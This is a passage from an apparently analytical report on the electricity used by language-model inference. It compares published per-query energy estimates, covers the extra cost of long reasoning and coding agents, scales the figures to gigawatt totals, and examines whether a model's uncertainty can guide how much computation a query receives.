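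In Oviedo and colleagues' formula, a server's total token rate is the speed one user sees multiplied by the number of users sharing the server. Outsiders can measure the speed but not the number of users. Jegham and colleagues argue that batches, the groups of requests a server processes together, stay below 16 because answers start within a second. They show that increasing the batch from four requests to eight cuts GPT-4o's energy by about 45%, and increasing it from eight to sixteen cuts it by another 43%. Their estimate of 0.42 watt-hours, for a batch of eight, would therefore be roughly 0.77 with a batch of four and 0.24 with sixteen. Larger batches are possible, since Erdil's formula gives an ideal size of nearly 300 short requests for an H100.

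Assuming a fixed batch size also biases the estimates. A server with a larger batch may answer each user more slowly while using less energy per token, but the method treats a slower answer as a sign of higher energy use. Jegham and colleagues estimate 29 watt-hours for a long query to DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own servers and 7.4 on Microsoft's, and attribute the difference to less efficient hardware and data centres. The difference could equally arise because DeepSeek puts more users on each server. They also estimate slightly more energy for a long query to GPT-4o mini than for one to the full GPT-4o, and conclude from the smaller model's slow answers that it runs on older chips. That result is doubtful because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI charged less than a tenth as much for GPT-4o mini as for GPT-4o.

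Jegham and colleagues compare their results with two company figures. Their estimate of 0.42 watt-hours for GPT-4o is close to the 0.34 that Altman gave without explanation. For Mistral Large 2, they estimate emissions of 1.09 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for 400 tokens, and Mistral AI reports 1.14. The closeness of the two Mistral figures is little evidence that the estimate is accurate, because only Mistral AI's figure includes emissions from making the servers.

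Estimates for open models are easier to check because outsiders can run the models and measure their energy use. For a 300-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B, Jegham and colleagues estimate 2.2 watt-hours, ten times the GPU energy that ML.ENERGY measured for slightly longer answers. Adding host processors and cooling to the ML.ENERGY figure would close only a small part of that gap. Jegham and colleagues' estimates for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B also differ from each other, by a factor of five for short queries and thirteen for long ones, although they assume the same hardware for both. The cause is more likely to be how hosting companies ran the models than the models themselves.

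These problems also apply to the widely quoted figures for GPT-5. The Rhode Island lab estimated that a medium-length answer of 1,000 tokens uses just over 18 watt-hours on average and up to 40, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher*. If each of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily requests used 18 watt-hours, the total would be 45 gigawatt-hours a day, which Tom's Hardware compares to the output of two or three nuclear reactors. According to the article, the absolute numbers may be far off because OpenAI might use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are up to four times faster.

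The 18 watt-hour figure also appears to describe heavy reasoning rather than ordinary use. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a medium-length query uses 17.15 watt-hours with GPT-5's reasoning set to high and 2.33 with minimal reasoning, while a short query with minimal reasoning uses 0.67. Multiplying the highest figure by the number of requests sent to ChatGPT greatly overstates the total, because GPT-5 sends simple questions to a faster variant. The estimates are reasonable evidence that long reasoning makes a query use several times more energy, but poor evidence of how many watt-hours it uses.

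### Matching closed models to open ones

Sustainable AI Group's CLEER dashboard replaces some of these assumptions with measurements. Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at the software company Salesforce, founded the group (Goldman, 2026, *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*). The group measured open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs. For each closed model, it finds the open models with the closest observed performance and uses their measured power curves to estimate a range of energy per token. It then adds the energy for host servers, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution.

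Measuring power under realistic load is clearly better than multiplying a server's rated power by a guessed percentage. But researchers still have to assume that the open model they measure is a good match for the closed one, and a poor match could produce a large error. Open models differ in energy use by a factor of up to 300 on some tasks in the ML.ENERGY tests, according to Michigan Engineering (2026). Two models may also answer at the same speed even though one runs on newer chips or serves many more users per server.

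The dashboard's settings also affect the result. Its default PUE of 1.45 is an American average, and using Google's 1.09 instead would lower the electricity estimate by about a quarter. CLEER also assigns every model the same number of tokens, so it underestimates the electricity used by a model that writes unusually long answers. Users can change the PUE, but they have to supply the typical answer length themselves.

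### Do independent tests support the low figures?

Most of the low estimates come from companies that sell access to AI models. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft would all benefit if the public thought of a query as cheap, and Oviedo and colleagues advise policymakers to avoid "alarmist claims drawn from narrow benchmarks". Epoch AI does not serve models, but its 0.3 watt-hours is a calculation. Measurements of open models by people outside these companies are a better test. Llama 3.1 70B has figures from six sources:

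| Source | Energy per query (Wh) | How the figure arose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | 1.72 | Measured without batching, GPUs only |
| Jegham and colleagues | 1.27 | Estimated from response speed, with overhead |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.09 | Simulated for a busy server, 8-bit weights, with overhead |
| Caravaca, cited by Oviedo and colleagues | 0.08 | Measured under production conditions, 16-bit weights |
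| ML.ENERGY | 0.04 | Measured with batching, GPUs only |
| Delavande and colleagues | 0.024 | Measured with a serving program, mostly short answers |

Differences in answer length account for some of the spread. Even so, all three measurements on well-utilized chips were below the Microsoft estimate, while the two high figures come from a test without batching and a method that relies on a guessed batch size. If Oviedo and colleagues had chosen their assumptions to make AI look efficient, independent tests should have found higher energy use for this model.

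Microsoft's estimate agrees less well with ML.ENERGY's for Mixtral 8x22B. ML.ENERGY's figure, adjusted to 8-bit weights, is 0.11 watt-hours, while Microsoft's median is 0.06. ML.ENERGY counts only the GPUs, which use 58% of the energy in Google's breakdown. If the same share applied here, the full figure would be about 0.19 watt-hours, or about three times Microsoft's median.

The estimates agree well for larger models. ML.ENERGY's 0.21 watt-hours for Llama 3.1 405B becomes about 0.36 with the same adjustment, close to the 0.39 that Oviedo and colleagues calculate. The adjusted figure would be about 0.5 in a data centre with the industry-average PUE of 1.52. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, four times as many as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o. A few tenths of a watt-hour is therefore a credible figure for a short answer from a large model on a busy server,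 even without relying on companies' own claims.

Benchmarks cannot show how busy a particular company's servers are. Large providers have enough traffic to fill their batches for much of the day, but a small service, or a university running its own model for a few hundred people, may not. The high estimates can be realistic for these smaller operators. BLOOM's figure of 4 watt-hours per request was a correct measurement of a large model that was idle most of the time.

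## Long reasoning, software agents and the total demand for serving

A short answer uses a few tenths of a watt-hour. Chatbots also work on some questions for minutes, and programmers give whole jobs to agents that call a model dozens or hundreds of times. These requests can use ten to a thousand times as much energy as a short answer. An adaptive method has to exploit these differences, because it saves energy only where some requests get more computing than they need.

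### What reasoning adds

Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a query to a large model uses 0.31 watt-hours, assuming a median answer of 300 tokens. For a median of 5,000 tokens, which is common for reasoning models, they calculated 3.91 watt-hours with the same models and hardware, about 13 times as much. The second figure is probably too low, because they assumed that servers produce tokens just as fast beyond 4,000 tokens, where the speed tests they used stopped.

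Yang and Armour directly measured the effect of reasoning on energy use in 86 open models with 0.8 billion to 400 billion parameters. They ran seven sets of test questions on six hardware platforms, from a single gaming card to a server with eight H100s. They kept the batches full and recorded only the GPUs' energy. Some of the models let the user switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights, which gave 44 pairs of otherwise identical configurations. Switching reasoning on multiplied the energy by 3.7 on average.

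The accuracy gained from the extra energy varied widely. The median gain was 4.5 points out of 100, but Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points, and eight of the 44 pairs scored lower with reasoning than without. Part of the loss came from the limits on answer length, which ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. A model that reached the limit before stating its answer got the question wrong, and reasoning raised the share of cut-off answers from 3% to 17%.

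Raising the token limit above 32,000 helped all four models that Yang and Armour retested, but they used up to 6.1 times as much energy. With the last doubling of the limit, one model used 1 additional watt-hour for each extra point on a mathematics competition, while another used 239.

Models that already scored well without reasoning tended to gain less from it. In each of three size classes, at least one model with reasoning switched off came within five points of the best score while using a quarter to a sixth of the energy. Much of the reasoning in these tests therefore changed few answers. But these results are averages over whole sets of questions, so a server can't use them to identify which individual questions it could answer without reasoning.

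### Why the last tokens use the most energy

In the four retested models, tokens near the end of the longest answers used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those near the beginning. Most of the increase came from the growing KV caches. They already filled nearly all the memory available, so as the answers got longer, the number of requests running at once fell to between 19% and 37% of its initial level.

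Each step reads about as much memory as before, and so takes about as long, but produces fewer tokens. Power hardly falls, and the energy per token follows from a simple division:

energy per token = power / tokens per second

A server that draws 94% of its initial power but produces tokens at 19% of its initial speed uses 0.94 / 0.19 = 4.9 times as much energy per token.

If shrinking batches are the main cause, the effect should disappear when a server handles one request at a time. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model in this way on two sets of mathematics problems. Answers to the harder set averaged 10,506 tokens and answers to the easier one 1,800, yet both used 29.8 joules per token. (This counts the whole server, without batching.)

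A longer cache also takes more energy to read, even without a batch. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) lengthened the text from 128 to 1,800 tokens on four small models. Energy per token rose by 17 to 18% in two models with full-sized caches, and by 3 to 4% in two that share keys and values. Chains of reasoning can be far longer than 1,800 tokens, so their energy per token could rise more.

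Ending a long chain of reasoning early on a busy server therefore removes the tokens that use the most energy, so the share of energy saved can be larger than the share of tokens cut. Token counts are less reliable for comparing energy use between models. Yang and Armour found that ranking models by the number of tokens they generate puts 18 to 24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy. Two of Google's Gemma models generated almost the same number of tokens on the same card, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

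### How an agent multiplies model calls

An agent is a program that lets a model work through a job in steps. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries it out, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which chooses the next action. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated road trip in which six messages from the user led to 18 model calls and 13 uses of other software.

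Each call repeats everything that came before. Providers usually keep the KV cache between calls, so the server reads the earlier text from the cache instead of processing it again. Billing records list these repeated tokens as "cache reads".

Three sets of logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show how quickly an agent's model calls and energy use add up. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, found that his median session made 24 model calls and processed 592,000 tokens. He estimated that he used 41 watt-hours per session and 1,300 watt-hours on a median working day, when he often ran two or three agents at once. The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* covers eight weeks of heavier use by Zeke Hausfather, who typed 1,138 prompts, which triggered more than 14,000 model calls. He estimates about 150 watt-hours per prompt and 600 per median session.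 Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, studied ten weeks of work by one engineer and applied two different energy models to the same records.

| Source | Work covered | Tokens | Estimated energy | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | One median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| The Climate Brink | Eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh (70 to 330) | 53 Wh |
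| Vartziotis and colleagues, counting cache reads | Ten weeks | 0.99 billion | 248 kWh (105 to 585) | 250 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, counting output only | The same ten weeks | 0.99 billion | 10 kWh (7 to 14) | 10 Wh |

The token counts come from Anthropic's records, but all the energy figures are estimates. The first two estimates agree partly because both assume that a cache read uses a tenth of the energy of a new input token, based on Anthropic charging a tenth of the price. Hausfather also used Couch's rates for one of his three methods.

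Cache reads made up about 95% of the tokens in the engineer's records and 96% in Hausfather's, while the model's output made up about 0.4% in both. In the engineer's longer sessions, the average call read 70,000 cached tokens at the start and 372,000 by the end. The total energy therefore depends heavily on the energy needed to read each cached token.

### How much does re-reading cost?

The lower of the two estimates by Vartziotis and colleagues comes from EcoLogits, an open-source tool that counts only output tokens and so leaves out the energy used for re-reading. Their own model adds the energy of reading the entire cache for every new token, and this reading makes up about 90% of the energy it assigns to the servers. But they checked the model only against requests with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, hundreds of times shorter than many calls in these sessions. They place their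 result at or near the high end of the plausible range.

Measurements on open models suggest a much smaller role for re-reading. Cho, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Long Live the Librarian!*, ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. They recorded the GPU's energy above idle during each model call and fitted a formula to the results. For a 27-billion-parameter model on a B200 chip, in millijoules:

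energy of a call = fixed part + 34 × new input tokens + 2 × cached tokens + 3,512 × output tokens

An output token used about 1,700 times as much energy as a cached one. With a single agent, cached tokens were 96% of all tokens, but at these rates they account for only about 8% of the energy. A system with several cooperating agents processed 41% fewer tokens per bug than the single agent, but used more than twice the energy because it generated more than twice as many output tokens.

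Panigrahy and colleagues found something similar when they interrupted agents and made them recover. Keeping the cache avoided 86% of the fresh prompt processing but saved only 8% of the energy used after the interruption. Their conversations were short, at no more than 7,333 tokens.

Cached text probably matters more to energy use in a commercial service than in either experiment. Cho and colleagues appear to have run one call at a time, since they attributed the chip's energy above idle to the call in progress. Batching reduces the energy per output token, but it doesn't reduce the energy used to read caches, because requests don't share them.

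As a rough check, applying the rates that Cho and colleagues measured to the engineer's ten weeks gives 4.5 kilowatt-hours of GPU energy for a 27-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's models are probably larger, and the rest of the data centre also uses energy, so the total is more likely to be tens of kilowatt-hours than 248. This estimate is uncertain because the rates come from much shorter conversations.

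The disagreement also affects advice to users. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting a new session for every task would have cut energy use by up to 61%. Cho and colleagues tested a cruder way to shorten the context, which removed all but the five most recent results from files and commands. Energy use rose in every setting and the agents fixed fewer bugs, because they had to search again for the removed results. Clearing the context between unrelated tasks may still save energy, since the next task doesn't need the old material.

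### Measured energy for a whole task

Luo and colleagues ran an agent on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with no other work on its two-GPU server. The server used 2,989 kilojoules (830 watt-hours) per task, equivalent to about 35 minutes at its average power of 1,406 watts. On the same server, one of the harder mathematics problems used 87 watt-hours and one of the easier ones used 15.

Cho and colleagues measured 16 watt-hours per task for a single agent, on the same benchmark and with a model of the same size. Three differences explain the gap of about 52 times:

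- Luo and colleagues counted the whole server, and the GPUs used only 56% of its electricity.
- Their agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, against 15,400.
- The remaining factor of about nine comes from the hardware, the number format and the treatment of idle time. Cho and colleagues subtracted idle power and counted only the model calls. In the other experiment, the meter kept running while the agent tested its code. GPU power then fell from about 800 watts to 150, but the ordinary processors stayed busy.

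The figure of 830 watt-hours is too high for an agent on a commercial service, because it was measured without batching. Per output token, the agent used 63 times as much energy as the same server did when it was busy with ordinary chat. The mathematics problems, which also ran one at a time, used 32 times as much as the chat. Most of the increase therefore comes from the lack of batching, and the agent's pauses and long context add only a factor of about two. A provider can batch calls from many agents, though their large caches limit how many fit in a batch.

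Tasks that fail also use energy, so Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, argues for counting energy per completed task instead of per prompt. Panigrahy and colleagues define such a measure:

energy per success = average energy per run / share of runs that succeed

In one test by Panigrahy and colleagues, agents that continued after an interruption used 1,208 joules per run and succeeded in 24 of 30 runs, or 1,510 joules per success. Agents that repeated the interrupted step used more energy per run, 1,295 joules, but succeeded 27 times, which lowered the energy per success to 1,439 joules. Each run used only about a third of a watt-hour because a small model did simple tasks and the measurements excluded idle power. An adaptive method could likewise use less energy per run but more per success if it caused enough additional runs to fail.

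### From queries to gigawatts

Oviedo and colleagues also calculated the electricity needed for a billion queries a day. If all the answers are short, the servers need 0.73 gigawatt-hours a day, including an allowance for quiet hours, spare machines and networking. That is 0.73 watt-hours per query, more than twice the median of 0.31, because the total includes that allowance and the minority of answers much longer than the median answer.

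If a tenth of the queries are long, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours a day, and the long queries use about 60% of it. Halving the energy of those queries would save about 0.5 gigawatt-hours a day, while halving the energy of all the others would save about 0.3. Oviedo and colleagues assumed the one-in-ten share so that long queries would produce roughly half of all tokens, as they do in public data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

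They also state that 10 billion queries a day would use around 1.2 terawatt-hours a year, assuming short answers and efficiency improvements that providers have not yet fully adopted. Without those improvements, the total would be 2.7 terawatt-hours, or 6.2 if a tenth of the queries were long.

If a tenth of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries were long, answering them all would take 4.3 gigawatt-hours a day, or an average of 0.18 gigawatts. The query count dates from July 2025, and use has probably grown since. Ostrovsky puts ChatGPT's audience at roughly a billion people a week in June 2026.

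The available totals cover very different things:

| Demand | What it covers | Average power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| A billion short queries a day | Inference for text only | 0.03 |
| A billion queries a day, a tenth of them long | Inference for text only | 0.07 |
| 2.5 billion queries a day, a tenth of them long | Inference for text only | 0.18 |
| A million engineers using agents like the one in the ten-week study, at the higher estimate | Inference for coding agents | 0.12 |
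| AI computing worldwide, mid-2026 | All AI, including training and research | Tens |
| Data centres worldwide, 2024 | All data centres, including those without AI | 47 |

The last row comes from the International Energy Agency's 2025 report, which Yang and Armour cite. The agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expected that to more than double by 2030, with AI as a major cause. The figure for AI computing comes from Ostrovsky, who compares it to New York state's peak demand and says that data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year. Ostrovsky's figure is two years newer than the agency's estimate, so dividing one by the other doesn't give AI's share of data centres' power use.

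If "tens" means at least 20 gigawatts, the ChatGPT queries in the table would account for less than 1% of AI's power. Even if the estimate per query were several times too low, they would still account for only a small part of the total. The rest includes training and experiments, other companies' services, image and video generation, and agents, but there is no public breakdown.

Token counts don't settle the matter either, because some tokens take far less energy to process than others. The Climate Brink puts an ordinary chat exchange at around a thousand tokens, so ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily queries would total about 2.5 trillion tokens. Hausfather averaged 57 million tokens a day, so about 44,000 people working as he did would process just as many, but almost all of theirs would be low-energy cache reads. Forecasts based on token volumes also depend heavily on the usage they assume.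 *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, first assumed 140 million tokens for eight hours of agent work and later cut this to about 10 million after a reader pointed to data from real use.

### How much of the power goes to inference?

An adaptive method can reduce only the inference part of AI's electricity use. In a 2022 paper, published before ChatGPT existed, Google attributed about three fifths of its machine-learning energy use to inference. Chkir and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 90%, but that is inference's share over the lifetime of a widely used model. A company's current electricity use also includes experiments and models it never releases.

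One estimate of inference's share at Anthropic is far lower. Couch scaled his own electricity use per dollar of spending up to the company's revenue of about $10 billion a year, which gave 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You of Epoch AI, who suggested the check, estimated that inference took more than 8% of Anthropic's total capacity of over a gigawatt, or at least 80 megawatts. The two results are not fully independent, because Couch derived his energy rates from You's earlier analysis of ChatGPT. Both date from January 2026, and Couch notes that his could be too low because subscribers may get more tokens per dollar than customers who pay by the token. If inference used about a tenth of Anthropic's power at the time, halving the energy of every answer would have cut the company's electricity use by about 5%. At Google's older share of three fifths, the saving would be 30%.

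## The argument for letting uncertainty decide how much to compute

Adaptive computation is any method that spends different amounts of computing on different inputs. One family of these methods uses the model's own uncertainty as the guide: the system stops early when the model is confident and continues when it is not. The case for saving electricity in this way rests on five premises:

1. Inputs differ in how much computation they need.
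2. A cheap measure of uncertainty shows which inputs need more.
3. A system can cut computation where uncertainty is low without losing quality.
4. Avoiding calculations avoids electricity use.
5. Savings per query lower the total demand for electricity.

The argument needs all five premises. The first has reasonable support, since the model Luo and colleagues tested wrote almost six times as many tokens for hard mathematics problems as for easier ones. The second has to hold before the last three matter, because a system that can't tell which inputs need more computing will cut computing in the wrong places. Whether the third holds depends on the method, the fourth on the hardware, and the fifth on whether cheaper queries lead people to send more of them.

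Some proponents of this argument work in Bayesian deep learning, which treats a network's weights as a probability distribution instead of one fixed set of numbers, so that predictions reflect doubt about the weights. In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to image classifiers that can stop early. They note that estimating uncertainty usually adds computation, but propose using the estimates to reduce computation and total energy use. They counted arithmetic operations but didn't measure electricity. In *Anytime Uncertainty in (Bayesian) Deep Learning*, Jazbec describes a doctoral project at the University of Amsterdam to find uncertainty estimates that adapt to the computing time available. For language models, the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) states the general principle of spending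 effort where confidence is low and withholding it elsewhere.

### Measuring uncertainty

The simplest signals come from the probabilities that a model computes anyway. One is the highest probability the model gives to any output. Another is the margin, which is the highest probability minus the second highest. A third is entropy, which takes the whole distribution into account:

entropy = −(sum over all outputs of p × log₂ p)

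If a model gives one output a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outputs. With only two outputs, all three signals rank cases in the same order, but with more outputs they can disagree:

| Probabilities | Highest | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
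| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and five outputs at 0.1 each | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.16 |

By margin, the second case is the most uncertain. By entropy, it is the third.

For a language model, these numbers describe the next token, which can be uncertain because a sentence could begin in several ways, even if every version would state the same fact. A system can avoid this problem by answering the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measuring how much the final answers disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) calculates the entropy of the votes for each answer and divides it by the logarithm of the number of answers sampled. The result is 0 if all the answers agree, 0.41 if three out of four agree, and 1 if they all differ. For longer answers, a method called semantic entropy first groups the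 responses by meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement.

The remaining signals are either learned through training or stated by the model. A probe is a small network trained to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the answer will be right. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) trains the language model itself to predict, while it writes, how good the answer will be and how many tokens remain. A user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage.

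### Ignorance and chance

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question itself, as when a photograph shows two objects but the classifier has to name one, or when a prompt has two readings. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even a perfect model could not resolve an ambiguous prompt. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) considers this division too crude for language models.

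Epistemic uncertainty is too crude a category for deciding how much to compute, because it includes both gaps in knowledge that more computing can fill and gaps that it can't. One question in a benchmark of model confidence is about the third decimal digit of a square root multiplied by another square root. A model that is unsure at first can work this out with more steps. Another question is about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. If the answer isn't in the model's weights, more reasoning won't produce it. In both cases, a model could give two answers equal probability, and the entropy would be the same.

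### When uncertainty gives the wrong signal

A fair coin is the clearest counterexample to the second premise. A model that gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each has the highest possible entropy, and its prediction is exactly right. A system that computes more whenever entropy is high would do the most computation on this question without improving the prediction.

The same problem arises in practice when the correct answers in a dataset are partly random. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studies cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the input to a larger one if its confidence is low. On inputs whose correct answers are random, neither model can do better than chance. The small model's confidence is low, so the cascade runs the larger model without improving accuracy.

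Questions with many good answers can also look uncertain. Asked to name a European city, a good model will give different answers each time. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that methods based on agreement between answers wrongly count this variety as uncertainty. It also found the opposite error on ambiguous questions, where models tended to settle on one reading and answer it confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that telling an error predictor whether a question was ambiguous improved its predictions with every model and dataset tested, but training the predictor required examples already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

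Confident errors are more harmful because they lower the quality of answers instead of just wasting electricity. If a model is wrong but sure, the system stops early and the mistake stands. Asking the same model again doesn't help if it repeats the wrong answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, studied this problem with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. In the 5% of cases where a model's repeated answers were most consistent, the other models disagreed with it significantly more when it was wrong than when it was right. Comparing models therefore exposes some confident errors, though it would miss a misconception that all five had picked up from similar training data.

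### Expected benefit

The coin and the confident error point to the same flaw. Uncertainty describes how likely the current answer is to be wrong, while the decision depends on how much more computing would improve it. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that the best possible rule for a two-model cascade is to run the larger model only if:

P(larger model is right) − P(smaller model is right) > c

Here c is the gain in accuracy needed to justify running the larger model. For the coin toss, both probabilities are 0.5, so their difference is zero and the cascade should stop. Suppose that on another question the smaller model has an 80% chance of being right and the larger one 95%. A rule based on confidence would escalate the coin toss before this question, although only this question would benefit from the larger model.

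The formula also explains why confidence often works well. If the larger model is equally reliable on every input, the difference depends only on the smaller model, and low confidence identifies the inputs that gain most from the larger model. Confidence fails when the larger model does well on some subjects and badly on others. It can also fail when new inputs differ from the training data, because the smaller model's probabilities may then be misleading.

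Similar rules apply to other ways of spending more computing. *CODA* (2026) treats the length of a chain of reasoning as the quantity to choose: the model should continue as long as a few more tokens raise the chance of a correct answer by more than those tokens cost. Nguyen does the same for repeated answers. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that the next attempt is the first correct one, after m attempts, is:

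benefit of one more attempt = p × (1 − p)^m

After two attempts, the benefit of a third is 0.009 for an easy question with p = 0.9 and 0.019 for a very hard one with p = 0.02. It peaks at 0.148 when p = 1/3. Another attempt therefore helps most on questions of medium difficulty, and a system that always spent the most computing on the hardest questions would waste much of it.

In practice, p is unknown, so Nguyen estimates it from disagreement between answers. The default version of the method asks each question twice, stops if the two answers agree, and divides the remaining attempts evenly among the other questions. Even with this crude measure of uncertainty, accuracy was 2.3 points higher on average than when every question got the same number of attempts, with the same total number of attempts. But the rule treats two matching answers as certainly correct, so it makes no further attempts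 when both answers contain the same error.

*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) measured the benefit directly, on a task in African languages that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Moving from a low-compute setting to a high-compute one corrected a wrong answer for 24.7% of inputs, made a correct answer wrong for 11.2%, and didn't change whether the answer was right for the other 64.1%. Using the high-compute setting for every input would therefore raise accuracy by 13.5 points. A perfect selector would use it only for the 24.7% of inputs it corrects and gain 24.7 points, so choosing well can both reduce compute and improve accuracy. No real selector is perfect, but these figures give an idea of the possible gain.

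The amount of computation should therefore depend on the expected benefit of computing more, which uncertainty can stand in for under some conditions. The drawback of using expected benefit is that it has to be predicted, because it depends on the result of a calculation the system hasn't done yet. According to *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a reliable estimate of the uncertainty that can still be reduced "remains the central unmet need".

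### Can a model's confidence be trusted?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. An overconfident model makes an adaptive system stop too soon. If the overconfidence is uniform, the operator can correct for it by requiring higher confidence before stopping, because the inputs are still ranked correctly from least to most certain. Uneven overconfidence is worse because it makes the ranking wrong, and no threshold can fix that.

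In 2023, Meronen and colleagues found that an image classifier was severely overconfident at its intermediate outputs. They measured this by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the error was about 0.18, meaning that confidence differed from accuracy by about 18 percentage points on average. They then applied the Bayesian treatment only to the last layer before each output and averaged each output with the earlier ones, which reduced the error to about 0.02.

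Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 1.2 points at a budget of 100 million operations per image. Part of the gain came from better decisions about when to stop, since accuracy also improved when the researchers used their method only for those decisions and kept the original network's predictions. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the original networks were already fairly well calibrated, and the full method raised the smallest network's calibration error from 0.019 to 0.052. The large gains on CIFAR-100 may therefore not carry over to networks that start out better calibrated.

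Recent language models vary a great deal in how well their stated confidence predicts whether they are right. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, which is the score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence.

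That comparison is a weaker criticism than it seems, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.24. But no perfectly calibrated model can score above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and the larger model of each generation scored better in all three companies' families. *Why Don't You Know?* reports a similar pattern, using a measure of how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On questions that tested the limits of the models' knowledge, GPT-4.1 scored 0.855, while two open models with 8 and 12 billion parameters scored about 0.43. This is a problem for cascades, where the small model's confidence decides whether the large one runs.

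A model's internal numbers may be a better guide to whether its answer is right than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear calculation on those numbers gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but that the models' stated confidence is almost unrelated to that estimate. Training can narrow this gap. After the calibration training in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of the model's remaining errors came with low confidence, and its rate of confident errors fell more than tenfold. Operators with access to the weights can use either approach, but customers who only have the provider's interface usually have to rely on stated confidence or repeated answers.

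### What the signal costs

Any electricity spent on estimating uncertainty reduces the saving. As a share of the normal computation:

net saving = (share of inputs cut short) × (saving on each) − (cost of the signal)

Suppose a system stops computing early on half of its inputs and saves 60% of the computation on each. This saves 30% of the total, before counting the computation needed to estimate uncertainty. If the estimate adds 3%, the net saving is 27%. Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble of five equally large models would instead add 400%, far more than the 30% saved.

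The output probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model already computes them to choose each token. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) timed several other signals on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A learned probe added 0.04% to the running time, while semantic entropy added 350% and another sampling method added 700%. The probe in *SpanUQ* (2026), which marks the uncertain passages in an answer, added less than 3%. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates both kinds of uncertainty with a single backward pass, the calculation normally used to adjust the weights in training. This was 46 to 107 times faster than sampling methods.

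These figures are running times, and few researchers have measured energy. *The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021) measured it for small networks on portable devices. Methods that run the network several times use proportionally more energy, and estimating uncertainty in a single pass used up to 28 times less energy than the alternatives.

Semantic entropy is calculated from several complete answers, so it is available too late to shorten the first one and can only help decide whether to compute more. Using repeated answers to measure uncertainty adds little computation only where the system would have generated them anyway, as in Nguyen's method, where the first two answers also count towards the final vote.

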